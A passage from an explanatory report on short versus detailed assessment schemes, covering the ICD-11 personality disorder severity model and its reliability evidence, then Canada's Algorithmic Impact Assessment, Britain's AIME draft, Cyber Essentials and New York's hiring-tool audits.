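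Hopwood and colleagues also cited a survey of 337 psychiatrists and psychologists, who clearly preferred the AMPD's traits to the old types. They were lukewarm about its scale of functioning and its redefined types. These results are awkward for the societies, which wanted to keep those types, and for the WHO, because ICD-11 requires a rating of functioning and makes the traits optional. However, the survey did not cover the community health workers for whom the WHO wanted a simple scheme.

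### The Heidelberg compromise

The WHO met representatives of the three societies and then set up a Task Group with members from the societies and the original Working Group. Over several months, it became clear that the societies' representatives would accept a dimensional model if it gave clinicians more information about the individual patient. In September 2017, the Task Group met in Heidelberg with the support of Sabine Herpertz, the first author of the critique and then president of the international society. When the critique came out the following month, the critics had already won some of what they wanted.

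The table sets the main objections beside the changes that Reed reported.

| Objection | Response |
|---|---|
| The severity levels are vague and concentrate on relationships and harm | Fuller descriptions, which also cover the self, emotions, thinking, behaviour and distress |
| The traits are too broad to guide treatment | A core feature and a list of common signs for each trait |
| Services will not know what is wrong with a "severe" patient | A complete description includes the traits, in settings that can manage it |
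| Patients with borderline personality disorder may lose treatment | An optional borderline pattern |
| The WHO should keep the named types | No change, apart from the borderline pattern |
| Researchers have hardly tested the draft | Field tests of the revised guidelines, under way in 2018 |

These changes made the simple scheme more complicated. In the original proposal, severity depended mainly on how badly the patient got on with other people and on the risk of harm. After Heidelberg, the clinician also had to consider things like identity, self-worth and control of emotions. The rating probably describes the patient better as a result, but it is also harder to make, and because it is required, village health workers face the extra difficulty as well as specialists.

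The borderline pattern and the fuller trait descriptions, by contrast, add nothing to the health worker's task, because both parts are optional.

### Science, pragmatism and politics

In *The Development of the ICD-11 Classification of Personality Disorders*, Tyrer, Mulder and colleagues (2019) call the classification an amalgam of science, pragmatism and politics. The Working Group had argued that only a dimensional system fitted the evidence, and it kept the assessment to two steps for clinical utility. The borderline pattern was added later, after resistance from people who wanted to keep the personality disorder types and what Tyrer and colleagues describe as lengthy discussion.

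Participants and observers explain that addition in different ways. Reed and colleagues say it was meant to keep patients in care during the change from ICD-10 and to help clinicians find people who may respond to certain psychotherapies. Mulder describes it as a pragmatic way to appease specialists, who feared for research funding and treatment. According to Psychiatric News' *Dimensional Model of Personality Disorder Incorporated Into ICD-11*, the model's creators added it reluctantly after strong criticism from some professionals. A post on The Mental Elf, a mental health research website, blames political pressure from "the borderline lobby".

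Reed left it to future research to determine whether the borderline pattern adds anything to the traits. Mulder, Horwood and Tyrer (2020) call it redundant in *The borderline pattern descriptor in the International Classification of Diseases, 11th Revision*. Two of the three had sat on the Working Group that left the pattern out, and Mulder warns readers to expect an author of a new classification to promote it. But a label that adds no clinical information may still help a patient whose insurer will not pay for therapy without it.

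## What later evidence says about the WHO's choice

When the WHO adopted the severity scheme, nobody had compared it with the AMPD in the kind of clinic the WHO had in mind. Most of the later research comes from specialist services in rich countries, but it still gives some idea of how much a short rating captures, how well clinicians agree under each model, and what they lose by recording less.

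### How much a few ratings capture

A single severity rating works only if people who are badly affected in one respect tend to be badly affected in others. Kerber, Macina and colleagues (2026), in *Determining essential dimensions for the clinical approximation of personality disorder severity*, tested this on 534 people in Germany and Switzerland, nearly all patients. The study used long interviews and questionnaires. Some of the interviews covered the AMPD's 12 subcomponents of functioning. Others, based on the work of the psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg, also covered aggression and defence mechanisms such as denial, which are largely unconscious ways of coping with conflict and stress.

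Kerber and colleagues combined the scores into a general factor, a single estimate of how severe each person's problems were, which accounted for 73% of the variation the scores shared. The four interview ratings that came closest to this factor were defence mechanisms, the desire and capacity for closeness, the sense of self, and the understanding of other people's experiences and motives. Any two of these accounted for 82 to 91% of the differences between people on the general factor. All four together did no better than the best pair, defence mechanisms and closeness.

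Neither manual includes defence mechanisms in its assessment, and recognising them may take an experienced clinician. For clinicians short of time, Kerber and colleagues therefore recommend at least the other three ratings, which they say do not require extensive training.

The percentages are inflated, as Kerber and colleagues acknowledge, because the ratings that predicted the general factor had also helped to define it, much as pupils' marks in maths and English help predict a total that includes them. The raters also scored closeness near the end of the interview, after hearing about the patient's identity, goals and empathy, so they knew much more than a clinician who asked only about closeness would. Many scores were missing, and only 291 of the 534 people had an AMPD interview. Kerber and colleagues leave testing a short assessment on its own to future research.

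Questionnaires did less well. When Kerber and colleagues used patients' own answers to predict a severity score based only on the interviews, the best four scales accounted for 61% of the differences between patients, and all the scales together for 65%. Dozens of extra questions added only four percentage points, while relying on patients' answers left about a third of the variation unexplained. By analogy, shortening an audit form would lose less information than letting the deployer fill it in.

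The gap between interviews and questionnaires is probably smaller than it appears from these figures, since only the interview figures are inflated. The two kinds of interview correlated at 0.81, so a score on one accounts for about 66% of the variation in the other (0.81² ≈ 0.66). By this rough measure, patients' questionnaires match an interview about as well as the two kinds of interview match each other.

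Self-report may still work worse for some patients than for others. Several studies of a 14-item questionnaire for ICD-11 severity suggested that it picks up inward distress, such as anxiety, better than outward behaviour, such as aggression. But Martin, Sellbom and Bach (2025), in *Validation of the Personality Disorder Severity for ICD‐11 (PDS‐ICD‐11) Scale*, gave it to 233 Danes in treatment for both addiction and personality problems, 101 of them in prison, and found that across the whole sample the scores correlated about equally with inward distress and outward behaviour.

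However, the prisoners scored 10.5 on average, below the 12 points that indicate a mild disorder by Danish norms. The rehabilitation patients averaged 13.3, although the prisoners were more antagonistic. The prisoners may really have functioned better, or they may have seen less wrong with themselves than a clinician would have. The study used only self-reports, so Martin and colleagues could not tell which.

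### How well clinicians agree

If the AMPD is too complicated, clinicians who use it should often reach different results. Researchers measure agreement on a yes-or-no diagnosis with a statistic called kappa, and agreement on a score with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Both are 1 when assessors agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

Clark, Ro and colleagues (2024), in *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence*, assessed 607 people in the American Midwest. Half were psychiatric outpatients, and half were residents whose screening test suggested a personality disorder. Steijer, Steingrimsson and colleagues (2025), in *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview*, tested the AMPD's official interview at a specialist clinic in Gothenburg. For ICD-11, *Reliability of the ICD‐11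 personality disorder severity ratings and diagnosis* (2024) gives reliability figures for four clinicians who rated the same patients.

| Study | Model | Cases and raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | AMPD | 54 recorded interviews, which a second interviewer rated again | Any personality disorder: kappa 0.67. Overall severity of traits: ICC 0.83 |
| Steijer and colleagues | AMPD | 38 patients (one left out of the analysis), whom two clinicians interviewed separately | Level of functioning: ICC 0.57. Trait domains: ICC 0.10 to 0.56 |
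| *Reliability of the ICD‐11 personality disorder severity ratings and diagnosis* | ICD-11 | 46 patients, four clinicians | Any personality disorder: kappa 0.77. Overall severity: ICC 0.89 |

The severity scheme did better, but the Swedish study was a harder test than the American one. Its two clinicians saw each patient about 13 days apart on average, so the patient could tell them different things. Clark and colleagues' second raters listened to a recording of the first interview. Agreement tends to be higher with recordings, though separate interviews are closer to ordinary practice. If the four clinicians in the ICD-11 study all judged the same interviews, their figures have the same advantage. The Swedish patients also all had severe problems, and when patients differ little, even small disagreements between raters lower the ICC.

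Training probably mattered too. The Swedish psychologist had received four hours of informal training, the psychiatrist had taken a four-day workshop on the functioning part, and neither had formal training in rating the traits. One gave antagonism scores that were, on average, twice as high as the other's. In a Norwegian study that Steijer and colleagues describe, the 33 patients also had two interviews each, and the raters agreed considerably better. They included inexperienced clinicians and undergraduates, whom colleagues had trained after a two-day workshop. In an Italian study, raters trained for six months on each part of the interview.

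The Norwegian result counts against the view that the AMPD is too complicated for non-specialists. If undergraduates can learn to rate functioning, perhaps a community health worker can too. But experienced clinicians taught the undergraduates, and a clinic without them would be more like the Swedish case, or worse.

The Swedish figures also cast doubt on Kerber and colleagues' shortcut. On the desire and capacity for closeness, one of the three ratings they recommend, the two clinicians agreed no better than chance (an ICC of −0.07). The clinicians also agreed poorly on every part of empathy. They agreed better on the total, because errors in 12 ratings partly cancel out. With only three ratings, each error affects the total more, so a shorter assessment may need better-trained raters.

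The ICD-11 scheme was also somewhat less simple in its own reliability study, where the four clinicians used an 18-item form with written descriptions to guide the score on each item. The study recommends that researchers develop structured interviews as well. Its good results therefore apply to the severity scheme when used with a fairly detailed aid. They do not indicate how well two village health workers would agree if each had only the general descriptions of mild, moderate and severe.

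### Why so few clinicians use the AMPD

Clinicians seem to like dimensional models more than they use them. *Dimensional models of personality disorders* cites several surveys in which clinicians supported such models, and Kerber and colleagues, citing a 2019 meta-analysis, say that ratings of functioning have high clinical utility. Yet Clark and colleagues found very little evidence that anyone uses the AMPD in practice, except perhaps in clinics that train psychologists.

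They offer several explanations, only some of which concern complexity. American insurers pay by diagnostic codes that follow the old list of types, so clinicians who use the AMPD still have to choose one of those types. The trait questionnaire is free, but most practices lack the software or staff to score and interpret its 25 scales. The official interview is long, costs money and requires training. Clinicians may also fear that the new model would pick out different patients from the ones they know.

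Clark and colleagues tested that last worry and found it largely unwarranted. About 54% of their participants had a personality disorder under the old model and 49% under the AMPD, and agreement on who had one was high (a kappa of 0.74). But the same interviewer usually made both sets of ratings, which must have raised the agreement. For individual disorders, such as avoidant or narcissistic personality disorder, agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

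They base their case for dropping the AMPD's six named disorders on these results. Only about half of the people with an AMPD diagnosis fitted any of the six, and a third of those who did fitted more than one, which made their labels confusing. Everyone with a diagnosis, however, had a level of functioning and a set of traits. Clark summarises a 2022 review of the AMPD's clinical utility that also recommended removing the named disorders.

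Without the named disorders, a clinician could rate only the five broad domains, which would make the AMPD about as short as ICD-11 with every option used. No one has tested whether that version would still be too complicated for clinics that cannot train their staff.

### Traits and the choice of treatment

The WHO made severity compulsory and traits optional, but some evidence suggests that traits are more informative. In the research that Clark and colleagues review, adding trait scores to a measure of functioning almost always improves predictions, while the evidence that adding functioning to trait scores does so is mixed. Poor functioning also occurs with depression and other conditions, so a high severity score does not point specifically to a personality disorder.

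*Dimensional models of personality disorders* is more favourable to severity, calling it a robust predictor of prognosis and a better guide to impairment than the named types. Both views can be right, since this paper compares severity with the old diagnoses and the other compares it with traits. A health worker deciding whom to refer may only need to know the likely course of the illness.

A therapist needs to know more than that, and traits are an obvious candidate. Clark and colleagues suggest treatment guidelines organised by trait and mention an existing psychotherapy protocol for negative affectivity. However, the same 2022 review called for studies of whether the AMPD helps clinicians select treatments, and *Dimensional models of personality disorders* calls for field trials of whether patients do better when clinicians use a dimensional model. It is reasonable to believe that an ICD-11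 diagnosis loses something useful when a clinician skips the traits, but nobody can say how much until researchers run such trials.

The severity rating may capture some of the trait information anyway, because functioning and traits overlap so much that their questionnaires contain nearly the same items. For example, "Getting close to others has little appeal to me" measures functioning, and "I don't deal with people unless I have to" measures a trait. One study found that each of four trait domains corresponded to one element of functioning: disinhibition to self-direction, antagonism to empathy, detachment to intimacy, and negative affectivity to identity. A clinician who recorded which elements were impaired would thus have a rough trait profile, but under ICD-11 the clinician codes only the overall level of severity.

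### The borderline pattern

Mulder and his co-authors considered the borderline pattern redundant once a clinician had recorded severity and traits. Research on the AMPD gives them some support. Clark and colleagues quote the editors of a 2022 journal issue on the model, who saw wide agreement that removing the model's six named disorders, including borderline, would lose no information because functioning and traits already represent them. In Clark and colleagues' own data, the traits that make up the AMPD's borderline disorder correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.30 on average. Two patients with that diagnosis can therefore differ a good deal, and their trait profiles would record the differences.

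This support applies only partly to ICD-11. The editors had in mind a model with 25 facets, each rated by degree. A clinician using ICD-11 marks five broad labels as present or absent, which makes impulsivity, fear of abandonment and sudden anger easier to miss. The borderline pattern could therefore still be useful in ICD-11, even if it is redundant in the more detailed model.

A fair test would rate patients on severity, traits and the borderline pattern, and check whether adding the pattern improves predictions of self-harm or of response to therapy. Researchers have had few tools for this. In 2025, Clark knew of only one questionnaire for the ICD-11 traits that also covered the pattern. The label has a practical use apart from prediction. Borderline personality disorder accounts for almost half of recently published research on personality disorders, so a clinician who records the pattern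 can more easily find the studies that apply to the patient.

### Who counts under a shorter definition

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), also in ICD-11, is a clearer case of a short definition changing who gets a diagnosis. DSM-5 lists 20 symptoms of PTSD, while the definition proposed for ICD-11 had six, two for each of three features: reliving the event, avoiding reminders of it, and a sense of current threat. Among the 3,746 Danish trauma survivors in *Less is more?*, 30.4% had PTSD under DSM-5 and 22.6% under the proposed ICD-11 definition.

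The DSM-5 and ICD-11 definitions of PTSD gave the same result for 82.4% of participants. The totals imply that roughly 13% qualified only under DSM-5 and 5% only under ICD-11, so the people who met the shorter ICD-11 definition were not just the clearest DSM-5 cases. Someone with flashbacks, avoidance and constant watchfulness, but no marked change in mood or beliefs, could have PTSD under ICD-11 but not DSM-5.

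Most of the difference came from two of the seven groups. Among people with whiplash injuries after road accidents, the rate was 31.4% under DSM-5 and 18.3% under ICD-11. Among adult survivors of incest, it was 67% under DSM-5 and 52.1% under ICD-11. In the other five groups, which included bereaved parents and victims of rape and assault, the differences were not statistically significant.

For the whiplash patients, the lower figure may well be the better one, because DSM-5 counts poor sleep and poor concentration, which pain can cause without psychological trauma. The result for the incest survivors is more worrying. DSM-5 also counts guilt, shame and withdrawal from other people, which are common after childhood abuse. ICD-11 has a separate diagnosis for these wider effects, complex PTSD, but it also requires the three core features. Some survivors who would be diagnosed under DSM-5 may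 therefore have no diagnosis under ICD-11.

*Less is more?* could not show which rules were right. It also used a questionnaire written for an earlier edition of the DSM, which had no question on reckless behaviour, one of the 20 DSM-5 symptoms. Other studies disagree about the size of the gap. One found twice as many cases under DSM-5 (6.7% against 3.3%), and another found almost no difference (3.0% against 3.2%). A health ministry that switches to the shorter definition should still expect its count to change, and should check which groups of patients the change affects before it reports that PTSD has become rarer.

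### The missing evidence from poorer countries

Hardly any of this evidence comes from the countries the WHO wanted a simple scheme for. Kerber and colleagues studied Germans and Swiss, and the reliability studies of the AMPD come from the United States and Europe. Clark and colleagues call for samples from outside rich Western countries, and *Dimensional models of personality disorders* calls for models developed across cultures rather than exported from the West.

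Martin and colleagues mention one exception, a study of the 14-item severity questionnaire among adolescents in Peru. The adolescents' answers formed two dimensions, apparently inward and outward problems, whereas the answers of adults in Europe and the United States had formed one. Age may explain this difference just as well as country does. But if the answers of Peruvian adults also formed two dimensions, a single severity rating would leave out more about patients in Peru than about patients in Denmark.

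None of these studies measured coverage either. A country can adopt ICD-11 for its national statistics even if none of its village clinics rate personality disorders, so the number of adopting countries is not enough to establish coverage.

### The American roadmap

The American Psychiatric Association is now considering a layered arrangement for its whole manual. Its January 2026 roadmap divides an assessment into four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab describes the diagnostic part in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026). A clinician with limited information could record a broad category, such as psychosis, and its severity, while one who knew enough could record a specific diagnosis with further details.

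The level of detail would therefore depend on what the clinician knows about the patient, not on whether the clinic is a specialist one. A doctor in a well-equipped emergency department might record only "psychosis" on the first night, and a colleague could make the diagnosis more specific a week later. Aftab worries that the broad categories will have the same low status as the manual's current "unspecified" diagnoses, especially because the committee expects to reuse their codes.

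DSM-5 recommended an optional WHO questionnaire on disability but printed it in Section III, alongside the AMPD, and many readers concluded that it was not ready for routine use. The committee has learned from this and now wants daily functioning and quality of life among the essential elements of the manual. Busy clinicians could likewise neglect ICD-11's trait specifiers, because they have little reason to complete an optional part of the diagnosis.

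A compulsory assessment can still be hard to carry out, however. The committee's experts on functioning reviewed many questionnaires and found none with all the qualities they wanted. They warn that even the short ones they favour, with 12 questions on disability and 16 on quality of life, may be impractical in many clinics. If 28 questions are too many, the AMPD's 220-item trait questionnaire has little chance of becoming routine, even in the United States.

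Commentators disagree over whether the roadmap is too detailed or leaves too much out. One in Psychiatric Times (2026) finds the diagnostic part "too onerous", and *The DSM needs more than revision* argues that further refinement could make the manual more complex without making it more useful. The paper proposes keeping broad categories as a starting point and putting more effort into understanding each patient's situation. Aftab calls it an "inexcusable oversight" that none of the four parts covers personality traits, which help therapists choose a method and anticipate difficulties with a patient. According to Clark, a separate proposal to move a dimensional model of personality disorder into the manual's main text was still under review in early 2025.

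The committee's experts on social conditions want clinicians to record problems such as poverty, poor housing and discrimination. They see a risk of "tokenism" if clinics use simple checklists and nobody follows up the answers. They also propose that patients with many such problems automatically receive more intensive case management. A short checklist would then work as a first stage, as long as the clinic had enough case managers.

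## Canadian and British questionnaires for organisations that use AI

Canada's federal departments must rate an automated system before using it to help make decisions about people. Like the ICD-11 severity scheme, the rating has a few levels, and higher levels require more work. But a department rates its own system, whereas a clinician rates the patient.

Britain drafted and then dropped a shorter questionnaire for small businesses that attached no duties to the result. Britain's older computer security certificate, Cyber Essentials, has run long enough to give some idea of what a short, voluntary check achieves.

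### How Canada scores a system

All new systems have needed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since April 2020. It is an online questionnaire run by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees administration across the federal government. According to the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The questionnaire is long, and the secretariat recommends that a team with several kinds of expertise fill it in. The layering comes after the questionnaire, in the duties that depend on the score.

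Each answer about risk adds points to a "raw impact score".

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The other 41 questions concern consultation, data quality, fair procedure and privacy, and are worth up to 77 points. A department deducts 15% from its raw impact score if it earns at least 80% of these points (62), and nothing otherwise. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The official bands are in whole percentages, so the points below are approximate.

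| Level | Share of maximum | Points |
|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0 to 25% | Up to 42 |
| II, moderate impact | 26 to 50% | 43 to 84 |
| III, high impact | 51 to 75% | 85 to 127 |
| IV, very high impact | 76 to 100% | 128 or more |

The deduction can move a system down a level. A raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which is Level III. With the deduction it falls to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II. The system then no longer needs a human to make the final decision, as Level III requires, so a department with good safeguards on paper can avoid one of the most important safeguards.

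Adding up points also limits how much one grave feature can count. A system that received every available point for its decision and its impact, and none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, and be placed in Level II. A real system would score some points in other areas, but it would need about 25 to reach Level III. A clinician using ICD-11 makes an overall judgement, and so can give more weight to a suicide attempt than to everything else in the file.

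The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The secretariat tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that has never looked into a risk gets a lower risk score than one that looked and found it.

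### An insurance backlog, scored step by step

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning model for old employment insurance claims whose benefit rate might have been wrong. The model sorted the claims by whether recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it the same. Staff could then close the claims whose benefit would stay the same and start with those most likely to change. The department completed an early version of the questionnaire, which had far fewer questions than the current one.

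| Area | Answers that scored points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3) | 3 |
| Decision | Concerns social assistance (1) | 1 |
| Impact | Replaces a human decision (3); effects are reversible (1) and brief (1); little or no impact on rights, health, economic interests or the environment (1 each) | 9 |
| Data | Personal information (4), used in decisions about the same people (2); several sources (4); security classification (1); federal control (1); department collected the training data (1) and the input data (1) | 14 |
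| Raw impact score | | 27 |

More than half of the points came from the data. The department also earned 27 points for its safeguards, including 15 for measures such as an audit trail and a way for claimants to challenge a decision. It earned none for consulting anyone outside government, and none for explanations, because the system could not give reasons. It had too few safeguard points for the 15% deduction, so the final score stayed at 27, which was Level 2 in that version.

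The department chose "little to no impact" for the question on economic impact because only about 10% of claims were likely to change and the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. But closing every claim unread would also have been right about 90% of the time. The department may have meant a more demanding measure of accuracy. Even so, the assessment has no figure for how many of the people owed money had their claims closed, which claimants would want to know. The department put the loss to someone wrongly denied an increase at $300 (median) or $900 (average). The average is so much higher because a few people stood to lose much more.

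Scores from different versions of the questionnaire are not comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, another assessment of an employment insurance system, has a higher raw score (30) but a lower level (1), probably because a later version had more questions and a higher maximum score. Level 1 does not require peer review or public notice.

A more recent case fits the current thresholds. In November 2025 the immigration department published its assessment of a system for students who want to extend their study permits. Immigration News Canada's *Canada’s New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) gives a raw score of 58 and 69 points for safeguards. On the current maximums, the sum is:

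Safeguards: 69 ÷ 77 = 90%, so the deduction applies

Final score: 58 × 0.85 = 49.3

Share of maximum: 49.3 ÷ 169 = 29%, which is Level II

This matches the published level. The system can find a routine applicant eligible but cannot refuse anyone. It passes all other files to an officer, and officers make the final decision on every application. A fault is therefore unlikely to cause a refusal directly. It could still leave applicants of one nationality waiting longer than others if their files went to manual review more often. The department plans to compare error rates between groups, which could reveal this.

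### What each level requires

The duties come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The table gives the main ones in the 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics | None | Required | Required | Required |
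| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Explanation | General, for common results | To each person refused a benefit or service | To each person refused a benefit or service | To each person refused a benefit or service |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
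| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At Level II, the expert can be an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, a contractor or an official from another part of government. The department must publish the review or a summary of it, or else publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

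Even at Level I, a department must test its data and model for bias, monitor results, consult its lawyers, tell people how they can challenge a decision and publish the assessment. Amendments to the directive in June 2025 strengthened transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability, and added more detailed questions to the assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

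### Missing, late and generous assessments

Few departments completed the assessment at first. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported that only two systems had been through it, although the rules covered every tool put into use since April 2020. An internal review had also found the rules too narrow because they applied only to decisions about members of the public. The government widened them in 2023.

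Departments have published more assessments since then. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists at least six from the immigration department alone, on study permits, work permits, visas and passports. But when the government compiled its first register of AI systems in 2025, it also had to use freedom-of-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records, because the assessments did not cover every system. Some of the systems they left out may have been outside the directive's scope.

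The directive requires departments to release the results of their assessments before a system goes into use, but some apparently published late. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of release as one of the challenges. The June 2025 amendments followed the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which asked for comments on proposed changes. Departments remain responsible for completing and publishing their own assessments.

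Generous scoring is harder to detect than a missing document, because each department answers the questions about its own system. If a department leaves the questions to its IT staff, the answers will come from people who know how the algorithm works but may know little about how losing a benefit affects a family.

Two published assessments show that officials can read the same question differently. Asked whether its clients were "particularly vulnerable", the employment department answered no for people with old unemployment claims. Public Services and Procurement Canada answered yes in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* of an AI assistant for staff who deal with a backlog of civil servants' pay problems, which added three points. The unemployment claims were no longer active, which may explain the "no", but most people would expect the unemployed to be more vulnerable than the civil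 servants.

The department also scored the pay assistant as having a moderate impact on health and well-being, worth two points, on the grounds that it would relieve staff of tedious work and make them less stressed. This counted a benefit as a risk. The assistant's raw score of 54 fell to 46 after the deduction, and it was rated Level 2. Scores like these can be unreliable even if both departments answered honestly.

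An outside reviewer can correct such errors. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes a review by data scientists at Canada's foreign ministry, who were asked, among other things, to validate the immigration department's own assessment. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review only at Levels 2, 3 and 4, so a department that wrongly rates its system at Level 1 avoids the review that could have found the mistake. This is like giving psychiatric patients a questionnaire about themselves and sending only those who report serious problems to a clinician.

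### Britain's AI Management Essentials

*AI Management Essentials* (2024), or AIME, was a draft self-assessment from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was for any business that develops or uses AI, but mainly for small firms and start-ups, which have less money and expertise than a Canadian federal department. The department distilled it from three longer documents: the EU's AI Act, an American framework for managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for governing an organisation's use of AI. It tested a prototype in three pilots with industry before asking for public comments in November 2024.

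The draft has 54 tick-box questions in ten sections:

- Internal processes: a record of the firm's AI systems, an AI policy, and fairness.
- Managing risks: impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation and data protection.
- Communication: ways to report problems, and information for users and other outsiders.

Most answers are "yes" or "no", or "for all", "for some" or "not for any". A firm that answers "no" can often skip the questions that follow. For example, a firm with no AI policy does not have to say how often it reviews one. A firm with almost nothing in place could finish after 26 questions. This helps firms that have the least time to spare, but it is the opposite of the Canadian scheme, in which worrying answers lead to more work.

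In AIME, a firm that buys its AI from a supplier must say whether it has full records of the training data. If it has none, it skips the next question, on whether it checked that data for harmful bias. Few small firms could get such records from a large supplier, so many of the firms AIME was meant for would skip the question about bias.

The questionnaire covers only how the firm manages AI and does not test any AI system. The department acknowledged this limit and said that AIME would not provide a certificate or count as compliance with the longer frameworks. It planned to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended improvements.

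### What the replies asked for

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology received 65 replies to its consultation, which it summarised in its *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026). Most respondents liked the tool and its structure. When asked what was missing, they named the monitoring of systems after deployment, staff training, and a stronger focus on ethics, particularly fairness and transparency. Some wanted closer links to the law. In the University of Southampton's *Responsible AI UK Response to the AIME Tool Consultation*, a national research network asked for clearer terms and for questions on accountability.

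Respondents also found the draft too hard, objecting to technical language, subjective questions, and levels of governance that seemed excessive for a small firm. Firms that use a supplier's model said they often could not see how the supplier had trained it. It is difficult to make a questionnaire cover more topics and also be easier to complete, so many respondents proposed different routes through it for firms of different sizes and roles. A café that uses a chatbot for bookings would then get fewer questions than a company that builds chatbots.

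The department had considered making AIME a condition for firms that sell AI to the government. Almost all respondents agreed that this would encourage good practice, but most also thought it could disadvantage small firms. Some suggested lighter requirements for small firms or small contracts, as some laws have. Others pointed out that someone would have to audit the answers, because firms would have an incentive to answer "yes" if a contract depended on it.

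In February 2026 the department announced that it would not publish AIME or require it in procurement. It accepted that the scope had been too broad and promised simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI. AIME therefore remained a consultation draft, and there are no completed assessments to show whether it would have helped anyone.

### Cyber Essentials as a precedent

The department had planned to model AIME's final format loosely on the readiness tool for Cyber Essentials, a certificate the British government launched in 2014. The certificate covers five basic controls against common internet attacks: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, access limits, and malware protection.

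Cyber Essentials has two tiers. For the basic tier, a firm completes a questionnaire, a senior person signs a declaration that the answers are true, and an outside assessor marks them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's computers. Both tiers require the same five controls, so Plus provides stronger proof that a firm meets the same standard.

Five controls can stop many cyberattacks because criminals try the same few weaknesses on everyone. The questions also have factual answers that an assessor can check, such as whether a laptop has last month's security update. AI systems fail in more varied ways, depending on what people use them for, and "Do you have clear definitions of fairness?" doesn't have a factual answer like that. A short AI audit would need questions as concrete as the one about updates, such as how many applicants the software rejected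 last year and how many of those decisions a human reversed.

Few businesses have taken up Cyber Essentials, even though it is simple and some government contracts require the certificate. In a 2024 government survey, about 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme and about 3% said they followed it. Roughly a fifth had controls in all five areas it covers, which means many firms had the protection without the certificate.

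These figures matter because the case for short instruments depends on wide coverage. In the invented example of 10,000 serious cases, the short instrument would have caught 210 if only 3% of sites had used it, compared with 1,350 for the full instrument. A short assessment makes wide coverage possible, but firms may still need a legal duty, a customer's demand or some other reason to complete it.

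### What the insurance figures can show

The government's impact evaluation of Cyber Essentials, published in October 2024, relied heavily on surveys and interviews. Most certified organisations believed that the controls protected them and that the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. People who have paid for a certificate may be inclined to favour it, so insurance data are more informative. According to figures cited by the government, organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents.

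The certificate may account for only part of this very large difference. Firms choose whether to apply, and those that do are probably already more careful. They may have better IT staff, newer computers or a manager who worries about security. Suppose careful firms make 8 claims a year per 1,000 firms and careless ones make 100, and all the careful firms but none of the careless ones get the certificate. Certified firms would then make 92% fewer claims even if the certificate changed nothing.

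The way firms get insurance may distort the comparison. Many small British firms receive some cyber cover automatically with their certificate, and a firm that forgets it has cover will not claim. Uncertified firms have to seek out a policy, and those that do may have had more reason to expect trouble. The bias could also run the other way if firms with valuable data are more likely both to get certified and to be attacked.

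The controls probably prevent some incidents, since installing updates promptly closes holes that many attackers use. But a regulator cannot use the 92% figure to estimate how many incidents it would prevent by requiring every firm to get certified. To estimate that, researchers could follow firms that got certified because a customer insisted on it, and compare their claims before and after with those of similar firms whose customers did not. AI audits would have the same problem. If hospitals that volunteered for an audit had fewer AI errors, the reason might be that they were better run to begin with.

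### What happens after the last question

If a town council bought software to rank families for public housing, it would score points under rules like Canada's for personal data, vulnerable clients and lasting effects, and might well reach Level III. Two outside experts would have to examine the system, and an official would have to make each final decision. Under AIME, the council could answer every question favourably, receive a good rating and keep using the software without anyone checking how it ranked any family.

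Canada's approach gives organisations a reason to understate their risks, because a high score means more work. When a certificate wins contracts, they have a reason to overstate their safeguards. A private checklist gives them no reason to do either, so it may get the most honest answers. It can help a small firm that already wants to do better, but it does little to improve firms that don't.

Canada could reduce the temptation to score low by sending some Level I systems for peer review at random. Suppose that 10 of 70 Level I systems belong in a higher level (invented figures). If reviewers examined seven of the 70, they would find one of the ten on average. The other nine would be missed, but departments would know that, for each Level I system, they had a one in ten chance of having to defend their answers to an expert.

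## New York City's bias audit of hiring tools

Under New York City law, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test them every year and must publish the results. Canadian departments, by contrast, rate their own systems. The New York audit is short and consists mostly of one simple calculation. But employers decide whether the law applies to them, and few have published an audit.

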